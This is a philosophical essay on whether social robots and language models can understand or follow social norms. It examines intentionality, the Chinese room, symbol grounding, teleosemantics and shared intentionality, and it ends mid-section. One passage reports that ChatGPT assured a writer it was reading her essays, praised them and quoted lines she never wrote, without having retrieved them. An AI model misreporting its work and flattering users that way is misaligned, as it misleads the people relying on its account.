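# Can artificial agents understand social norms? Intentionality and the "interacting automaton" objection

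## The question and the interacting automaton objection

Social robots are designed to interact with people interpersonally, for example as tour guides, language tutors or companions for the elderly. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do similar work in conversation. Both often behave as social rules require. A robot keeps a polite distance, a chatbot apologises, and either may wait its turn. Philosophers disagree about whether such machines understand these rules. Hakli and Seibt (2017) explain in *Sociality and Normativity for Robots* that the disagreement is deep because traditional conceptions of social interaction presuppose that every partner has consciousness, rationality, free will and the capacity to act on norms, yet experiments show that people are quite willing to accept robots as social partners.

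Fernández Castro, Hakli and Clodic (2020), in *What does it take to be a social agent?*, describe a robot crossing a room in a straight line towards the exit. Two people stand talking in the middle, with plenty of space between them. The robot takes the longer way round them. One possible explanation is that it was aware of a social norm against walking between people in conversation, because doing so would disturb them.

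The detour may have a more mundane explanation. A robot vacuum cleaner goes round a table leg, and nobody takes this as a sign of respect for the table. Engineers could produce the detour similarly, by assigning a high penalty to crossing the floor between two people who face each other. The route planner, which is the software that picks the path with the lowest total penalty, would then tend to avoid that space. Lindner and Eschenbach have developed a more refined framework of this kind, which Hakli and Seibt summarise. It assigns regions of space to the activities that people and objects make possible there, so a robot can plan a path that does not block what others are doing. The resulting behaviour looks considerate, although the framework does not represent what anybody thinks.

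The robot's path therefore cannot show whether the detour is more than obstacle avoidance. For it to be more, something in the robot would have to be about the two people and their conversation, and the robot would have to stand in the right relation to a norm.

### Aboutness, original and derived

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, points out that beliefs, judgements and desires have this property as well as intentions, so the term should not be confused with intending to act. Speaks also attributes intentionality to things outside the mind, such as a blue stripe on a map, which is about a river, and the needle of a fuel gauge, which is about the petrol in the tank. The name "Zeus" has intentionality even though Zeus does not exist, because the name purports to be about something.

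Franz Brentano, who brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental phenomena have it and that nothing else does. Maps and gauges seem to be counterexamples, because they are about things but are not mental. The best reply, according to Speaks, is to distinguish original from derived intentionality. A state has original intentionality if its aboutness need not be explained by the aboutness of some other state. It has derived intentionality if it is about something only because someone uses or interprets it that way. The blue stripe on a map stands for a river because mapmakers and readers treat it so, whereas a hiker's belief about the river doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it.

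Suppose the robot's memory contains an entry that its engineers label "conversation", with the coordinates of the two people. The engineers read the entry as being about the pair, but philosophers dispute whether it would be about them if nobody read it. One reason to think it would is that the entry changes when the people move and steers the robot. But a fuel gauge also changes with the fuel level, and connecting its needle to a cut-off valve would hardly give it a mind. Some philosophers distrust the distinction between intentionality that depends on an interpreter and original intentionality, which does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* reports that Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two, on the grounds that original intentionality is itself a product of natural selection.

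### What a social norm is

The other half of the question needs an account of norms, and the most exact one comes from Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*. Take a rule R, a population P and a type of situation S. S must have the structure of a "mixed-motive game", meaning that people's interests conflict but everyone could still gain from cooperation. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P consists of people who meet these conditions:

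- **Contingency.** The person knows that R exists and that it applies in situations of type S.
- **Conditional preference.** The person prefers to conform to R in those situations, provided that the expectations below are in place.
- **Empirical expectations.** The person believes that enough members of P do conform.
- **Normative expectations.** The person believes that enough members of P expect her to conform. For some people this is sufficient. Others need the further belief that those members want her to conform and may reward or punish her.

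In the example, R is the rule against walking between people who are talking. The interests conflict a little, since cutting through saves a few steps but everybody wants their own conversations left alone. A person who walks around the pair knows the rule, has seen colleagues walk around too, and believes the two talkers expect it of her and might frown if she didn't. Her preference for walking around depends on those beliefs. If she moved to an office where everyone cut through and nobody minded, she would cut through as well.

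That dependence separates a norm from a mere regularity. Bicchieri contrasts norms with the collective habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people keep up regardless of what they expect of others. Norms can also shape behaviour when nobody performs the action they prescribe. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. Nobody broke the norm of reciprocity, but a record of visible favours would not have revealed it. Bicchieri therefore distinguishes between a norm existing and people following it. A norm exists if enough people would conform given the right expectations, and people follow it once enough of them hold those expectations.

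A robot with a fixed penalty on the space between two people falls far short of these conditions. It has no information about a rule or about anyone's expectations, and it would keep making its detour in the office where everyone cuts through. A better machine might watch how people in the building walk, register frowns, and lower the penalty when both suggest that the local custom is different. Its behaviour would then vary much as the definition predicts, but it might still lack the expectations. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, describe normative expectations as second-order beliefs about what ought to be done. To have one, the robot would need a state that is about other people's attitudes, and whether it can have such a state is again the problem of original intentionality.

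### Matching a norm and following it

A system matches a norm when it behaves as the norm requires, whatever the cause. It follows the norm when it behaves that way because it takes the norm to require it. People often match norms by accident. For example, someone who walks round the two people talking to avoid a wet patch on the carpet matches the norm without following it.

Fernández Castro and colleagues build this distinction into their account of social agents. In their view, a social agent must not only behave as norms dictate but also be able to understand its own and others' behaviour in light of the expectations that norms create, and adjust what it does accordingly. Brandl and Esken, whose chapter Hakli and Seibt summarise, draw finer distinctions. Some animals conform to regularities that dominant members of the group enforce. Children of about three protest when somebody breaks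 a rule, which Brandl and Esken take as a sign that the children follow rules because others expect it. An agent fully grasps a norm only when it sees that the rule holds for every case of its kind, and Brandl and Esken think robots are unlikely to reach that stage.

Bicchieri stresses that people often follow norms without thinking, prompted by cues in the situation. The beliefs and preferences behind such compliance are dispositions, which a person may notice only when something upsets them. For example, a habitually truthful person may discover how far her honesty depended on other people's only when she finds herself among liars. The robot's lack of deliberation is therefore no objection, since the woman in the office probably turns aside without deliberating too. A critic has to show that the robot lacks the dispositions behind her unthinking detour, or that its dispositions do not amount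 to beliefs and preferences.

### Beings and automata

Long before robotics, people suspected that a machine could behave correctly without having a mind. Eighteenth-century craftsmen popularised this suspicion with their automata. Fuchs (2022) describes Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical flute player and his quacking, drinking duck, and the writing figure that Pierre Jaquet-Droz built in 1774, as ancestors of today's social robots. In the current debate, an automaton is a system whose behaviour is produced entirely by its construction and inputs, and which has no point of view or reasons of its own.

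René Descartes had already proposed two ways of telling such a machine from a person in Part V of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), which Massey translates in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*. One concerns speech. Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, and even words suited to what people do to it, such as asking what someone wants when touched in one place and crying out in pain when touched in another. But he thought it could not arrange words in enough different ways to respond to the meaning of whatever people said in its presence, as even very dull human beings can.

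The other test concerns action in general. A machine might do some things better than any person, but it would fail at others, which would reveal that it acts from the arrangement of its parts and without understanding. Descartes argued that each action needs its own arrangement of parts, while reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in every situation. No machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to cope with all of life. Skill at a single task therefore does not prove understanding, just as a clock's ability to measure time more accurately than people does not prove that it is wise.

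Both tests rest on a guess about how many situations a mechanism can handle, and that guess now looks wrong. Language models give relevant answers on almost any subject, and a single model can translate a letter, write a program and discuss a poem. By Descartes's speech test, they would count as having minds. Anyone who still regards them as automata has to distinguish them from beings with minds by something other than the range of what they do, and philosophers have proposed several such differences.

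Consciousness is the obvious candidate, since a conscious being has a point of view, but it is awkward to use as a test. Fernández Castro and colleagues leave it off their list of requirements because philosophers can imagine "zombies", beings that behave just like people but experience nothing, so consciousness need not show in behaviour. It may also be the wrong property. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness alone would not give a language model original intentionality. The paper supports this with a thought experiment about copying hieroglyphs, which a person can do with full awareness but no idea what the signs mean.

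According to Mark Bickhard, whose account Hakli and Seibt outline, organisms are systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium that have to maintain the conditions of their own existence, so things can go well or badly for them. An agent needs such a "stake in the world" to handle social conventions, because its interests drive it to establish relations with others and repair them. The robot in the example has nothing to lose if the two talkers take offence. Bickhard concludes that present robots only simulate social behaviour, though he allows that a robot with the right self-maintaining organisation might really be social.

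A related proposal is autonomy, meaning that an agent acts on its own aims and rules. The robot's detour serves its builders' purposes, and they could reverse it with an update. Other philosophers emphasize responsiveness to reasons. Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, grants that the aboutness of a language model's states is far more flexible than that of words on a page, but still classes it as derived because others cannot hold the model answerable for its commitments as a subject. In Tortoreto's view, training on human ratings of its answers only calibrates the model to norms that exist outside it.

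Something can have some of these marks without having the others. A rabbit has a stake in the world and very probably some experience of it, but nobody expects it to justify itself. Calling something an automaton therefore denies it one or more of these properties, and the argument depends on which ones the critic means.

### The argument

The interacting automaton objection combines these ideas. It has no single author, and its supporters differ over the details, but its structure is as follows:

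1. Following a norm requires understanding it.
2. Understanding a norm requires intentional states of one's own.
3. A system whose behaviour is wholly produced by its program or training has no such states.
4. Social robots and language models are such systems.

Therefore, social robots and language models do not follow norms. At most, their behaviour matches a norm, and their sociality is simulated.

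The argument is valid. Its premises are that following a norm requires understanding it, that understanding a norm requires having intentional states of one's own, that a system wholly produced by program or training has no such states, and that the robot is such a system. It follows that the robot has no intentional states of its own, so it neither understands nor follows norms. The final remark about simulation defines simulated sociality as interacting in line with norms without following any of them.

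The argument is valid only if each word keeps the same meaning, and "understanding" is the word most likely to change. A critic of the robot therefore needs one sense of "understanding" that makes both premises true. As a minimum, Fernández Castro and colleagues require an agent to recognise actions as conforming to a norm and regulate its behaviour accordingly. Premise 1 is easy to accept in this undemanding sense, but premise 2 is then open to doubt, since a machine might do the recognising and regulating with states whose aboutness is derived. If understanding instead means grasping why the norm binds everyone, premise 2 looks secure but premise 1 becomes doubtful, because many people walk round conversations without grasping this.

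The phrase "wholly produced by its program or training" raises a similar problem. People are also products of genes and upbringing they did not choose. Unless premise 3 rests on some feature of programs and machine training that evolution and education lack, it may imply that human beings are automata too.

Most of the dispute concerns premise 3. John Searle defends it with his "Chinese room", a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook written in English. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach a related conclusion. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are backed by certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Dennett's doubts about original intentionality count against the premise. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*,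 Goldstein and Levinstein treat the matter as open to investigation and examine language models using several theories of representation and of what it takes to be disposed to act.

Those who adopt a "social stance" resist premise 2, because they count a robot as a social agent if talk of norms and roles reliably helps to explain and predict what it does. Philosophers who think that norms rest on shared intentions accept the premise but set a stronger requirement. Few people reject premise 1 outright, though accounts of norm-sensitivity in animals weaken it by requiring only a basic responsiveness to what is appropriate. Bickhard and Tortoreto accept the conclusion for today's machines but leave room for a differently organised machine to which premise 4 would not apply. Johanna Seibt questions the last step because she thinks that there are several kinds of simulation and that an interaction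 can be social to a degree.

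## Whether a machine's states can be about anything

Premise 3 is that a system whose behaviour comes entirely from its program or training has no intentional states of its own. If so, the entry labelled "conversation" in the robot's memory is about the two people only because engineers read it that way. The best-known argument for the premise is Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980.

### The Chinese room

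Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying or leaving a tip. The program could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story, because Schank had given it general information about what happens in restaurants. Much of this information concerned social norms, such as paying and tipping. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

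In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle tests that conclusion by imagining himself doing the program's work. He is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read or confidently tell from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone. A third batch comes with more English rules that tell him which symbols to pass back out. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "background information," the second "a story," and the third "questions." They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the English rules "the program."

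The rules are so good, and Searle has become so quick at using them, that his Chinese answers match a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. Outsiders would find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands the English stories and nothing of the Chinese ones. A computer that runs the program does only what he does with the Chinese symbols, so Searle concludes that running the program does not make the computer understand Chinese either.

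The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also covers a later version, which Searle derived from three axioms:

- Programs are formal, or "syntactic". They operate on symbols by shape, whatever the symbols mean.
- Minds have contents, or "semantics". Their states are about things.
- Syntax by itself is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it.

It follows that running a program is not sufficient for having a mind. The argument depends mostly on the third axiom, which the room is meant to make convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this narrow conclusion from a broader one, that minds must result from biological processes which computers can at best simulate. The broader conclusion also requires the claim that brains cause minds. Searle infers that anything else with a mind would need causal powers at least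 equal to those by which brains produce one. He compares simulating a mind to simulating a rainstorm in London, which nobody expects to leave people wet.

Searle's early paper is about understanding, but he later tied intentionality to consciousness. In his view, a state has original intentionality only if it is conscious or could become so, and consciousness is a biological product of brains. On that view, a robot could have a perfect record of the two talkers' positions without any of its states being about them.

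Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded human beings as biological machines. He argued that a program alone isn't enough. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that no system whose behaviour comes from a program or from training has original intentionality. Such a system might also have cameras, wheels and a history, so the premise follows from Searle's conclusion only if none of these can supply what the program lacks.

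### Winch on statistics and understanding

Peter Winch had used Chinese to make a similar point in 1958, in *The Idea of a Social Science*. He wrote that having "a firm grasp of the statistical probabilities" for the occurrence of Chinese words is not the same as understanding Chinese, and that a person could have that grasp without knowing the marks were a language. Winch was writing about how to understand a society, though his remark now reads like a comment on language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a text.

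Winch was disagreeing with the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that researchers should check their interpretations of what people do against statistics about how people behave. Winch replied that a wrong interpretation needs a better one, which more statistics would not supply, because understanding an action means grasping its point. For example, a visitor might record every path people take across the room with the two talkers and learn to predict that nineteen in twenty will go round them. She could do this without realising that people go round out of consideration, and might suppose instead that they are avoiding a wet carpet.

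The comparison shows that knowing frequencies is different from understanding a practice, but it leaves open whether someone could come to understand a practice by learning frequencies. Children also learn words and manners from a limited sample of what people around them say and do, and their training doesn't rest on explanation alone. Whether a language model learns only frequencies or something more depends on what its internal states are about, which Winch's remark doesn't settle.

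### The systems reply and the robot reply

Many critics of the Chinese room accept that the man in it understands no Chinese. They say that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then contain nothing outside him, but he would still have no idea what the symbols mean.

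Defenders of the systems reply say that the memorising man may house a second system whose understanding he does not share. Searle thinks this begs the question. He argues that the part of the man that knows English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. But his answer also assumes that the man would notice any understanding that his activity produced. People don't notice most of what goes on in their brains, and no single neuron understands English. The man's failure to understand Chinese is therefore only weak evidence that the whole system doesn't understand it, although this gives no reason to think that the system does.

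The robot reply is an attempt to supply such a reason. It puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are causally connected with the things they stand for. Searle first points out that accepting this reply means admitting that symbol manipulation is not enough, which gives up the original claim. He then moves the man into the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and only follows his rules.

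The robot with the two talkers fits this description. A man inside it would receive a string of symbols that encoded the positions of two people, look up the string and return another that turned the wheels to the left. He would not know that there was a room, a conversation or a robot. Searle takes this to show that the causal connections add nothing. But his argument has the same weakness as before, since what the man knows need not settle what the robot's states are about. The robot's defender still has to explain how a physical state can come to be about something when nobody interprets it.

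### Grounding symbols and vectors

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this task its usual name, the "symbol grounding problem", in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more symbols, so the learner could never connect a symbol to anything in the world.

Language models convert words and pieces of words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than storing them as symbols with definitions. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether this makes any difference, since a vector that depends only on other vectors seems to have the same problem as a symbol defined only by other symbols. They retell a story by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which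 two castaways exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals and eventually cuts the line and answers both people itself. It has never seen a coconut, and its message about coconuts seems to mean nothing to it. Bender and Koller expected an unusual question, such as how to build a coconut catapult, to expose the octopus. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose that the castaways might never notice.

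One possible remedy is to give the machine senses. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to representations of how things look and of the features that distinguish them. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one set of representations to another. In their thought experiment, implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and engineers train a model to predict the recordings. The model would link the word "dog" to countless sights and sounds, but it would still have learned from records that other beings had made. Researchers also use "grounding" to mean relations between words, agreement between speakers, or links to a database. None of these explains "referential grounding", Coelho Mollo and Millière's term for the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for.

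### States that can be mistaken

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account of that connection from teleosemantics, a family of theories that Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske did much to develop. These theories begin with the information that effects carry about their causes, as smoke carries information about fire. But such information is everywhere, and it can't account for error. If a state were about whatever caused it, it could never misrepresent its object. Teleosemantics therefore holds that a state is about the thing it has the function of tracking, and that it has this function because natural selection, learning or training preserved it for tracking that thing.

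The standard example is a frog that catches flies. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026), a fly crosses the frog's visual field, cells in the retina fire and the tongue strikes. A frog whose detector fires at shadows or small metal pellets goes hungry. Over many generations, the frogs that survived and reproduced were those whose detectors tracked flies reliably. When a frog today snaps at a pellet, its detector is mistaken because it has failed to do what selection preserved it for, whether or not a biologist is watching.

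The flies in the frog's pond were also food, and small, dark, moving things, so it isn't obvious which of these the detector is about. Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the signal. The frog's digestion benefits only if food is there, so she takes the signal to be about food. Karen Neander thinks it is about small, dark, moving things, because these are what the frog's visual system can respond to. On her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly but been unlucky. For Dretske, a state becomes a belief when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates.

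Suppose engineers replace the robot's fixed penalty with a neural network that takes in camera images and chooses a path. They send the robot across thousands of busy rooms and adjust the network's connections after each trip, according to whether the robot interrupted anybody. The network eventually develops an internal state that switches on when two people are talking ahead and steers the robot round them. The state survived training because it carried information about conversations. On the teleosemantic account, it therefore has the function of tracking conversations, and if it switches on for a pair of mannequins, it misrepresents them as a conversation.

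This case has the same ambiguity as the frog's. If the talkers in every trial stood face to face, the training may have selected a state that tracks two upright bodies facing each other rather than a conversation. The engineers could reduce the ambiguity by adding trials with people who chat side by side on a bench and strangers who face each other in silence in a lift. The frog's case differs because its evolution included no corresponding trials with pellets.

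This example also exposes a weakness in premise 3, which treats programs and training alike. An engineer who writes a penalty by hand decides what it stands for, whereas engineers who train a network choose the goal but may not know which internal state will serve it or what that state will track. If teleosemantics is correct, training is one way a state comes to be about something in its own right, so the fact that a system was trained is no reason to deny that it has such states.

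### Whether language models meet the conditions

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model trained only on text can satisfy both the informational condition and the historical one, even though it has had no direct contact with conversations or flies. Information about the world reaches it indirectly, through what people have written. Most people have had no contact with enriched uranium either, but their thoughts are about uranium because they learned of it from others, and the model gets its information through the same chain of communication.

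The historical condition is harder to meet. Success at predicting the next word depends on the text, but developers usually train chatbots further on human feedback. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. One criterion for the rankings is truthfulness, which depends on how the world is. Internal states that help the model give true answers survive training because they carry information about the world. These states can also misrepresent the world, since a false answer fails a standard that lies outside language.

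Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models without this further training, though they think predicting moves in a board game may select for states that track the board. They also conclude that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about something. In a blog post about the final version of the paper, which appeared in February 2026, they write that attaching a language model to a robot does not by itself give the model's states anything new to be about. They contrast this with recent robots whose training links perception, action and success, so that some states persist because they help the robot change things as intended.

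Cojocariu calls this the strongest available case for grounding in language models but thinks it fails. The frog's detector has to track flies, because a frog that gets it wrong starves, whereas the chatbot's states only have to produce language that human raters accept as good. The raters know what flies and uranium are, and the model's connection to the world derives from theirs. Cojocariu thinks grounding begins with an organism's own encounters. A cat follows a mouse with great precision and concern without words, and a child can recognise cats before she learns what to call them.

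This objection is strong when raters judge an answer by how plausible it sounds. It is weaker when they check the answer, because the facts then help determine which internal states training preserves. It is weakest against a robot that engineers train on results. If the robot has to pick up a cup, its success depends on the cup's position, whatever a rater thinks. Cojocariu could still reply that the robot has no stake in the result, but teleosemantics does not require one.

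Another worry is that the account attributes aboutness too widely. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, observes that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller until it guides successful behaviour. A defender of teleosemantics can accept that such a controller has very simple contents, but then aboutness is little evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language. Their argument therefore threatens premise 3 if "intentional states" means any states that are about something in their own right, but it does not show that a language model has beliefs.

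### Cappelen and Dever's shortcut

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the larger conclusion but reject the method. In an earlier book, they looked for a theory of how a machine's words connect with the world. They now think this is the wrong place to start, because every such theory is more doubtful than the plain observation that ChatGPT can tell people that Paris is the capital of France. People don't wait for a solution to the grounding problem before accepting that humans can talk about Paris.

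They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They then assume that answering correctly is good evidence of knowledge, that knowledge involves belief, and that actions are evidence of intentions and goals. They conclude that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) cites this as an unusually broad defence of mentality in language models, though neutral on consciousness. Searle would reject that neutrality, since he thinks intentionality and consciousness belong together.

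Cappelen and Dever give the Chinese room little weight. They claim only that conversation is evidence of understanding, so the possibility of conversation without understanding does not refute them. Jones might be innocent even if he is found standing over a corpse with a knife, but the evidence against him is still good. A sceptic would have to identify what the room lacks, show that understanding requires it and show that language models lack it too.

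Cappelen and Dever also question the distinction between original and derived intentionality. They quote Searle's comparison of a thirsty man, a "thirsty" lawn and a French sentence that means "I am very thirsty". The man's thirst has intentionality in its own right, the lawn has none, and the sentence has it only through the people who use French. They reply with the example of Alex, who believes that quarks come in three colours. She can have this belief only because she learned the words from other people, and evolution shaped the perceptual systems behind her other beliefs. If an outside source makes intentionality derived, hers is derived too.

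This works better for the words than for perception. Evolution shaped Alex's eyes, but it has no thoughts from which her perceptions could derive their aboutness, whereas the thoughts of the raters who train a chatbot help to explain what its states track. Cappelen and Dever are right that an outside source does not make a system's intentionality derived, but they have not shown that the language model's intentionality is no more derived than Alex's.

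They start from the claim that the impression of talking to someone quickly disappears with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but survives long exchanges with a language model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that models can become less accurate as a conversation goes on, and that better performance might simply strengthen the tendency to see a mind where there is none. If so, billions of conversations would not be billions of independent observations, because the same bias could affect all of them.

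Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject an earlier step of the argument. They agree that a chatbot's sentence about Madrid has its ordinary meaning and is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this. They argue that the same words can express different things and that only a speaker's intention can determine which is meant. Stone and Stojnić reply that social conventions and the mechanical side of language production, which also operate in human speech, are enough to give the sentence a meaning, even if no mind produced it.

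Their main example is an exchange from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It assured her that it was reading "every word", praised the work and quoted lines she had not written, but it had not retrieved the essays. The assurance had to mean something in order to be false, but its meaning did not show that anything in the system was about her essays. Similarly, the words "I'm sorry" have their usual meaning in a chatbot's apology, but this does not establish whether the system has any state about the offence.

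### What a norm adds

Even if teleosemantics is correct and the trained robot has a state about the two people and their conversation, it might have no state about what one ought to do near them. Coelho Mollo and Millière use "descriptive normativity" to mean that a representation can fit the world or fail to. The robot's state is incorrect in this sense if it switches on for two dummies. But if the robot correctly detects two people talking and drives between them anyway, the mistake is the rude driving. Selection for tracking conversations explains only the first kind of mistake. To follow the norm, the robot must also be able to regard the driving itself as a mistake.

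The robot's state both describes a situation and guides action, but this does little to settle whether the state is about anything. A frog's detector registers a fly and triggers the tongue, just as the robot's state registers a conversation and turns the wheels. A robot vacuum cleaner also has a state that registers table legs and steers it around them.

The norm adds a standard for conduct, roughly that anyone who crosses the room should go round people who are talking if there is space. This standard is neither a description of the two people nor a prediction of what passers-by will do. If everybody cut through one afternoon, the prediction would be false, but the standard could still be in force and they would all owe an apology. It also covers crossings that nobody has made yet, and it applies to whoever grasps it. Social norms depend on people's attitudes, so grasping this one as a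 social norm means representing what people expect of each other as well as the two people talking.

Training might supply part of this content. If engineers adjusted the network whenever people objected to the robot's path, some state might come to track what people in the building expect of each other. Cojocariu's complaint about borrowed connections is weaker here, because people's approval and disapproval are part of what makes a social norm exist, whereas human raters are only intermediaries when the subject is uranium. However, the raters would have to share the expectations of those who use the room, and workers hired to judge videos of the robot may not.

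Even a robot that represented the norm correctly might not take it to apply to itself. An anthropologist can accurately record what the people she studies expect of each other without feeling obliged to do the same. A robot that used its knowledge of the custom only to predict where others will walk would be like her. If it also used that knowledge to choose its own route, it would take the detour, but the fixed penalty already made it do that. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed. Some point to attitudes that people hold together as "we", as Searle did in his later work on institutional facts such as money, and others to the practice of correcting mistakes and answering for them.

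## Whether understanding a norm takes shared intentions

Premise 2 is that understanding a norm requires intentional states of one's own. Some philosophers and psychologists think it also requires shared attitudes of the form "we do it this way here". If they are right, the objection to the robot no longer depends on premise 3. Training might give the robot a state that is really about the two talkers, but the robot would still not understand the norm against walking between them if it shared no such attitude with anyone.

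Brandl and Esken (2017), in *The problem of understanding social norms*, apply this idea to robots. They argue that we have no evidence so far that robots are social agents in a sense strong enough to require an understanding of norms. They start with animals, which matter because if creatures with little insight into other minds can be sensitive to norms, perhaps a robot can be too. They then discuss Searle and the psychologist Michael Tomasello before turning to robots.

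### Norms without mindreading

Mindreading, or "theory of mind", is attributing beliefs and desires to others. Norms seem to depend on it, since Bicchieri's normative expectations are beliefs about what other people expect. Andrews (2009), in *Understanding Norms Without a Theory of Mind*, concludes instead that some understanding of norms comes before mindreading and drives its development. On this account, people mostly predict each other without thinking about beliefs. They expect a waiter to take their order because that is what waiters do. They look for someone's reasons when something seems wrong, such as when a normally calm colleague is shouting obscenities at a girl in the street. To see that something is wrong, they must already have at least an implicit sense of how people ought to behave.

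Andrews also describes monkeys and apes that seem to have norms, although there is no evidence that they explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. Some capuchin monkeys play a game in which each puts a finger deep into the other's nostril or eye socket. They take turns, and a careless move could sever a fingertip or damage an eye. The primatologist Susan Perry suggests that the game tests the bond between them. In some chimpanzee groups, four hunters take the roles of driver, chaser, ambusher and captor. A chimpanzee's share of the meat depends more on what it did in the hunt than on its age or rank.

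Grasping a norm takes more than noticing something unusual. Someone who meets a left-handed person for the first time notices an exception to a regularity, but nobody has broken a rule. Andrews accepts this and limits the argument to exceptions that make people ask for reasons. But an animal without a theory of mind can't ask for reasons, so the case for animals has to rest on how they treat offenders. Andrews cites observations that animals ostracise or attack those who break social norms. This is relevant evidence, but an animal may also attack simply because it is angry at losing some meat.

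### Counting as, and acting as "we"

Brandl and Esken reject the view that sensitivity to norms needs no mindreading, drawing on Searle's theory of institutional facts, such as the fact that a piece of paper is money. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) sets out the part of the theory that separates people from animals. Searle grants that animals give functions to things. Some primates use a stick to reach bananas, and a Japanese macaque called Imo started washing the sand off her potatoes, a habit young macaques now learn from their mothers. The stick works because it is long, and water removes sand whatever anyone thinks, but a banknote buys things only because people go on accepting it as money. Searle calls this kind of function a "status function" and gives it the formula "X counts as Y in context C".

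The same description fits the floor between the two talkers. Nothing physical blocks it, but it counts as theirs while they talk and becomes ordinary floor again once they leave. A robot with a fixed penalty for crossing that floor treats it as a physical obstacle. It misses that the space is off limits only because people treat it that way.

Tomasello's theory concerns the attitudes behind such acceptance. When two people carry a table together, each understands the carrying as something "we" are doing, which is more than having matching plans. This is shared intentionality, and on Tomasello's view it also underlies norms, which express what "we" expect of anyone who is one of us. The chimpanzees' hunt need not involve shared intentionality, because each hunter might go where it has the best chance of getting meat, given where the others already are.

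Brandl and Esken then extend these arguments to robots, using their three stages of social behaviour: conforming out of self-interest to what dominant animals enforce, following a rule because others expect it, and treating the rule itself as binding. According to Hakli and Seibt, Brandl and Esken count only the third stage as a genuine understanding of norms, and they doubt robots will reach it, though they allow that robots may show behaviour typical of the first two.

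This standard seems too high for social norms. The woman who walks round the talkers would cut through in an office where nobody minded, so she follows the rule because other people expect her to. She is at the middle stage, where Brandl and Esken also place three-year-olds, yet she follows a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. If only the last stage counts as understanding, much ordinary politeness involves no understanding of norms. If the middle stage is enough, a robot's critic has to show that the robot behaves as if it were at that stage without grasping what people expect.

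### Children who protest

The best-known evidence that children reach the middle stage early comes from two studies by Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*. In the first, 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds learned simple games with made-up names. In "daxing", an adult used a bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. A puppet then announced that it was going to dax and tipped the board. In the control condition, the adult presented both actions as equally acceptable and did not name a game. The puppet said only that it would show the child something, then tipped the board.

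Three-year-olds used normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", significantly more often when the tipping was a mistake. Two-year-olds showed a difference only when the researchers also counted plain instructions such as "Take the stick!".

The second study made the conditions more alike. Another 24 three-year-olds learned a version in which one block served as a die, and its colour decided whether a player could put a block into a hole in a wall. Max announced either that he would dax too or that he would rather build. In both cases he then ignored the game and built something with the blocks. The children protested much more when he had said he would play. A further 24 two-year-olds, who learned a simpler game, also protested more in that case, but they did not use normative language.

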